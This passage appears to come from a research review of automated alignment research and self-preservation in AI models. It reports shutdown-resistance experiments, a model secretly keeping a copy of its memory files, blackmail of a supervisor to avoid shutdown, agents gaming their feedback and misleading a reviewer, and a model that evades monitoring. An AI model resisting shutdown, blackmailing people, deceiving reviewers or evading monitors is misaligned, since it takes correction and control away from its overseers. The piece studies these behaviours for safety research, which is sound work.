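Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, in 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

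In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an audit of all ten faults to 65 per cent, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. However, Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the model's score on that same kind of audit, so the comparison may make its method look better than it is.

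The agents sometimes tried to manipulate their own feedback. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that checked its plans. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they warn that agents more intent on a high score could cheat in worse ways.

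These results are strong evidence that developers can quickly correct faults they know how to measure. They barely address Müller and colleagues' argument, because the agents improved only outward behaviour on common, well-understood faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards if a failure is unknown or too rare to have a test. Each attempt in the experiment needed only about half an hour of training, so the agents would also be slower to correct failures that appear only after days of work.

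### When nobody can score the answer

Research on unfamiliar failures depends more on judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched experienced researchers' verdicts on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With so few pairs, the margin of error was about ten points either way. The researchers themselves agreed with these verdicts an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

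Even the human figure depended on careful selection of the judgements. The researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals. After discussion, they agreed on 68 per cent of the judgements they felt confident about, and on 77 per cent when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with clearly different scores. Developers who want to train AI systems to judge such proposals would therefore have to start from rather unreliable human feedback.

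Christiano argued in 2022 that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field, so people should be able to verify AI's contributions to safety research. *TASTE* doesn't refute this, because judging whether an idea is promising is different from checking a finished result. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that finished safety research can also contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then believe they had corrected a system when they had not. This could happen even if the AI systems doing the research were trying to help.

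In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. This is some evidence against frequent sabotage, but a limited number of trials cannot rule out rare sabotage.

Developers must also be willing to act on what they find. OpenAI monitors everything its GPT-6 Astra model does in internal use, including its written reasoning, and tests such models for misaligned behaviour before staff can use them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the company paused Astra's training earlier in 2026 after a safety incident involving other models. At launch, OpenAI disclosed that Astra sometimes tries to evade monitoring, but still released it to paying customers. OpenAI already knew about the fault, so better feedback would not have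 changed that decision.

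## Self-preservation in current AI systems

Zador, LeCun and Boudry expect AI systems to have no wish to survive unless people build one in or let the systems evolve in the wild. The computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* kills crew members to avoid disconnection and later pleads for its life. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, Boudry says he thinks such stories project animal instincts onto machines. Researchers can test this view by telling a model that someone is about to switch it off or replace it, and watching what it does. Some models resist, but the newest ones rarely do when the shutdown request is clear and they can check who sent it.

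### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models in 63,000 trials. They inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks and had a model respond. Some requests gave a reason, such as an emergency elsewhere or the cancellation of the task, and others gave none. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator.

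Models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench Verified (a standard set of programming tasks), 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (another set), and 1.4 per cent in recordings of real developers' work. Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi accounted for most of the failures. Biyani and colleagues also ran trials without signatures, and others in which they planted fake shutdown requests in data the models read during a task. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

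| | Failed to stop, could check the sender | Failed to stop, could not check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.8 27B** | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| **Kimi K3** | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| **Grok 4.6** | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| **GPT-5.6-Sol** | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| **Fable 5** | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

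An agent that obeys any text telling it to stop is easy to sabotage, so ignoring an unsigned request can be sensible. Fable 5 ignored 23 per cent of the genuine unsigned requests and all but one of the fake ones, but it always stopped when it could check the sender. Its failures to stop therefore seem to reflect doubt about who sent the request rather than a tendency to keep itself running.

Suspicion does not explain every failure. In the recordings of real work, 61 per cent of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In nearly a fifth, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, apparently by mistake. The most common reason the models gave was that the task came first. On one of the benchmarks, when Kimi was ordered to stop because it had used 95 per cent of its budget, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

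The models' responses to differently worded requests give a better clue to what they were protecting. In the recordings of real work, they ignored 2.7 per cent of plain requests to stop but only 0.3 per cent of messages saying that the task had been cancelled. Neither type of message mentioned terminating the system. The models probably complied more often with cancellations because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish, which would not matter to a system that valued its own operation.

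This method shows what a model does once a request arrives, but not whether it would try to prevent one or prepare for it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to comply gracefully with any shutdown. When its operator began to shut it down, the model copied its memory files, reasoning that it could not "risk being deleted". When told to remove the copy, it secretly kept another. The same model obeyed almost every request in Biyani and colleagues' trials. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so their case shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

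### How models judge their own replacement

A model might also protect itself by giving biased advice. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the test scores of an AI system in use and of a possible replacement that scored slightly higher on average. Each model judged the same scores twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement. The researchers counted how often each model recommended keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

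Grok 4 Fast, without extended reasoning, did this in 78 per cent of 1,000 scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 61 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5 per cent. When biased models played the current system, they often invented costs of switching, but they dismissed those costs when they played the replacement. A model that answered at random would score 25 per cent, so scores near that level mean little by themselves.

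Even the high scores need not reflect a wish to survive. In its second role, the model plays a system that is not yet in use and so has no position to defend, but it still argues for that system. It may just be arguing for whichever side it is assigned. More reasoning also reduced the bias. The score of one open model, gpt-oss-20b, fell from 70 per cent with little reasoning to 38 per cent with a lot. If the bias came from working out that survival is useful, more reasoning might have increased it.

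### The shutdown tests and the ambiguity in their instructions

The best-known shutdown experiment comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models had to request each problem with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

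Telling the models in advance to allow a shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but fell to 2 per cent when it was told that the instruction took priority over everything else. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that models resisted more when the researchers moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions and would normally carry more weight. Palisade later tested a robot and again saw some resistance, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026).

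Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were confused about which order to follow. In 1,000 trials of a similar experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight on to the command that would shut it down only 7 per cent of the time. Even saving its results first counted as a failure. Whenever the model failed to comply after being warned about the shutdown, its reasoning mentioned a need to finish the task or keep its progress.

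The researchers then changed the conditions:

- With an advance warning that a shutdown might come and that it should comply, Gemini complied immediately in 84 per cent of trials.
- When the instructions also ranked shutdown above the maths and explained how to comply, it did so in all 1,000.
- It still complied every time when they added that a newer model would replace it and that they would wipe it.
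- It also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers.

Neither o3 nor o4-mini resisted under the clarified instructions, in 500 trials each. These results count strongly against a robust drive to survive, because a drive like an animal's would not disappear when the instructions became clearer. But 1,000 trials without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent, and the researchers do not claim that their wording would work everywhere.

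One commenter on the post objects that a model may understand that shutdown would end its task and allow it only because it gives more weight to explicit instructions. It would then be reasoning as the convergence thesis predicts, and developers could not write an instruction against every harmful step such reasoning might suggest. Another commenter replies that protecting the task at hand is much less worrying than a wish to survive that persists across tasks. The second commenter is right that the tests give no sign of such a wish, but the objection still matters for an agent whose task never ends, because it would always have unfinished work to protect.

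Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from Palisade's study. The models were not doing anything harmful, the study used a single task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. Many final goals would also be harder to achieve after a catastrophe, so an agent might have reasons to accept a shutdown that prevented one.

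### Blackmail

In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail scenario, a Claude 4 model had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic later tested 16 models, and Willison quotes its finding that models from every developer turned to blackmail or other harmful acts in at least some cases.

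The models had an assigned goal in this scenario, and many gave it as their reason. One wrote that its primary goal was to serve American interests, which it could not do once decommissioned. Sceptics point out that researchers sometimes instruct models very forcefully to pursue a goal. Hinton cited an Apollo Research experiment as evidence of a wish to survive, but Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had instructed the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered.

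An assigned goal does not explain why a model would choose blackmail, since a human assistant with the same goal would usually accept the company's decision. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that Claude 4 fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Its safety training consisted mostly of conversations, with almost no examples of it using software tools. The model apparently took the emails for the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI had a name other than Claude.

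Kutasov and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the training data. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant turned down chances to misbehave, which reduced harmful behaviour across three scenarios from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also gave ethical reasons for the refusal reduced it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced a moral dilemma and the assistant gave advice, achieved the same reduction even though the conversations did not resemble the test. In another experiment, training on documents about the company's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

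According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test. The score is partly misleading for some of them. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being in an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent, as Lynch and colleagues report. Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training, also had a blackmail rate of zero and behaved better than Sonnet 4.5 in situations unlike the test.

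### A simulated struggle for food

The models in the experiments described so far had a task to protect. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) instead put language-model agents in a simulated world and gave them no goal in most trials. The agents moved around a grid, used energy with every action, and died when they ran out. They could collect food, reproduce, share energy, or kill other agents and take theirs.

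In the harshest version, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no food. The table shows how four of the eight models behaved with and without one added sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game.

| | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared energy | Shared, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
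| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the game because its aggression elsewhere reflected a real survival instinct. But GPT-4o could equally have been acting out whichever scene the instructions described. The difference may also be due to chance. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition, and with so few trials, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would appear about one time in twelve even if the extra sentence had no effect.

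In another test, agents had to fetch treasure within 20 steps. GPT-4o always fetched it when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when the path led through poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always fetched it in both versions. Refusing to enter the poison is weak evidence of a survival drive, because the agents were told that stepping on it would soon kill them, and an agent might die before reaching the treasure.

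The instructions also used the words "die" and "kill" and asked agents to describe their thoughts and feelings. Because the models were given no goal, they had to infer what a creature described this way would want, and in human writing such creatures usually want to survive. This study is therefore better evidence about the goals models infer when given none than about the goals they already have.

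### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four main explanations for self-preserving behaviour in these tests. The explanations imply different results when researchers change the instructions, the stakes or the training data.

| | Different instructions | Higher stakes for the system | Different training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitation of human text** | Behaviour follows the character and story that the instructions suggest | More resistance, as in a story about a threatened person or AI | Other stories and examples produce other behaviour |
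| **Reasoning from an assigned goal** | Resistance ends when the task ends, or when obeying a shutdown ranks above it | Little change unless the goal is also in more danger | Little change unless the model learns to care about other things too |
| **Habit of completing tasks** | Clear instructions weaken the habit but may not remove it | Little change; unfinished work matters more | More reward for finishing strengthens the habit, and reward for stopping weakens it |
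| **Artefact of the test** | Resistance disappears once the instructions are clear | More drama makes the situation look more like a puzzle | Practice on similar tests improves the score but not behaviour elsewhere |

Google DeepMind's experiment best supports the view that resistance to shutdown is an artefact of confusion, because clear instructions ended the resistance entirely. In a third of the trials where Gemini failed to comply, its output also questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, as it did in 89 per cent of the smaller number of failures after an advance warning. But confusion alone cannot explain why Grok 4 resisted in two-thirds of Palisade's trials after the researchers had told it to comply even if that meant not finishing the task, or why some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on.

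Raising the stakes did not change the behaviour of Gemini, o3 or o4-mini, which accepted being wiped and replaced. This is hard to reconcile with a survival drive, and shows that a threat to an AI's existence does not always trigger imitation. Ending the task did change behaviour. All three models accepted shutdown after finishing the maths, and the models in Biyani and colleagues' trials rarely continued a cancelled task. Both results are consistent with the models pursuing an assigned goal or having a habit of completing tasks.

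These two explanations are hard to tell apart. A model that reasons from its goal should be able to explain why it carries on, while one acting from habit may give no reason. In Biyani and colleagues' trials on SWE-bench, just over half of the failures came with no stated reason. DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6 per cent early in a recording to 6.1 per cent near the end. That rise is consistent with either a habit that strengthens as completion approaches or a calculation that little work remains.

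None of these studies included the direct test, which would be to train copies of one model with different amounts of reward for finishing tasks and then try to shut them down. Kutasov and colleagues found that blackmail and similar behaviour decreased during reinforcement learning, but their training environments targeted harmful behaviour. The result therefore does not rule out an effect from training that rewards finishing tasks, which is far more common.

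The strongest evidence for imitation comes from experiments that change the training data, including those on Claude. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained small language models on different amounts of writing about how AI behaves. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced a general measure of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent, while adding documents about badly behaved AI increased it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a more specific experiment that trained models on answers treating continued operation as valuable. In new scenarios, these models argued against shutdown, saying it would destroy unfinished work and working relationships.

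No single explanation covers all the tests. In the shutdown tests, models resisted mostly to finish their work, and unclear instructions made this worse. In the blackmail scenario, the assigned goal seems to have given models a reason to avoid replacement, and human stories seem to have given them an idea of how to do it. The tests also don't measure how often any of this happens in ordinary use, and *The Law of Stop* points out that there are no reliable figures for that.

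### The case for imitation, and its limits

Estep argues that mimicry explains the reported cases of self-preservation better than instrumental reasoning does. Estep thinks a system can conclude that it must survive only if it already has some concern for itself or a fixed final goal, and that current language models have neither. But temporary goals can affect behaviour too. An agent that spends an afternoon on a programming task has a reason to keep running that afternoon, even if it will have a different task the next day.

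In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler calls the route from human writing to AI behaviour the mimicry channel. Language models learn to model the thinking of people who value their own existence and seek power, and a suitable context can bring these patterns out. Drexler expects such patterns to be easier to change than an animal's drives. Anthropic's experiments provide some support for this, since training on a few million tokens of advice to other people almost eliminated the harmful behaviour they measured. But Sonnet 4.5's 7 per cent result shows that a pattern can remain in a model that passes every test for it.

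An AI system that only imitates a desire to survive can do as much damage as one that has it. Mitchell, who rejects Hinton's claim that chatbots want to survive, says that systems with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". Similarly, a person blackmailed by a model faces the same threat whether the model fears death or is continuing a fictional story. The difference matters more to developers, who can change what a model imitates by changing its training data or the role it plays. It may also matter over time, because a model could drop a role when the context changes, although an agent that reads its own earlier notes could keep the role going for weeks.

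### Inheritance through human text

Masumori and Ikegami explain their results by arguing that natural selection made people fear death, people wrote about that fear, and language models learn to predict what people wrote. AI can therefore inherit traits from evolution indirectly, even though no AI system's ancestors had to survive in the wild.

The argument that survival drives belong to evolved creatures overlooks an effect of pretraining. Pretraining favours accurate predictions of creatures that try to stay alive, and a model that makes those predictions well can also act on them. This is true even if, as the argument's defenders claim, training does not favour systems for keeping themselves in existence. Boudry may be right that HAL's fear of death was a human projection, but language models have since learned from many stories like HAL's, so such projections now help shape real machines.

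Models still inherit much less than an animal's drive to survive. An animal's fear comes with pain and hormones and works in every situation, while these models resisted shutdown in some settings and accepted deletion in others. Human writing also describes many people who put others first or accept death calmly. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its last energy in five of six trials. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and the researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human concern for others. Models learn a range of possible responses to shutdown or deletion from text, and later training influences which ones they show.

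The same inheritance from human writing makes trained AI less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares expected. Yudkowsky noted in 2001 that an AI might pick up retaliation from human literature, but their later argument that AI would have strange, unforeseeable goals gives this possibility little weight. Threatening to expose an affair is an ordinary human crime, and a reader of thrillers could have predicted that an AI would try it. Human writing is also full of kindness, and stories about kind AI systems made models less likely to blackmail people. Yudkowsky and Soares could still object that those models need not care about anyone.

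Human writing may contribute less to self-preservation in AI systems as training changes. Training on machine-generated text does not remove the influence of human writing, because the models that generate the text learned from it. Reinforcement learning could weaken that influence more, because it rewards whatever works, whether or not anyone has written about it. But developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train agents for long tasks, and an agent that has learned to complete its tasks may resist interruption even if it did not learn self-preservation from human writing.
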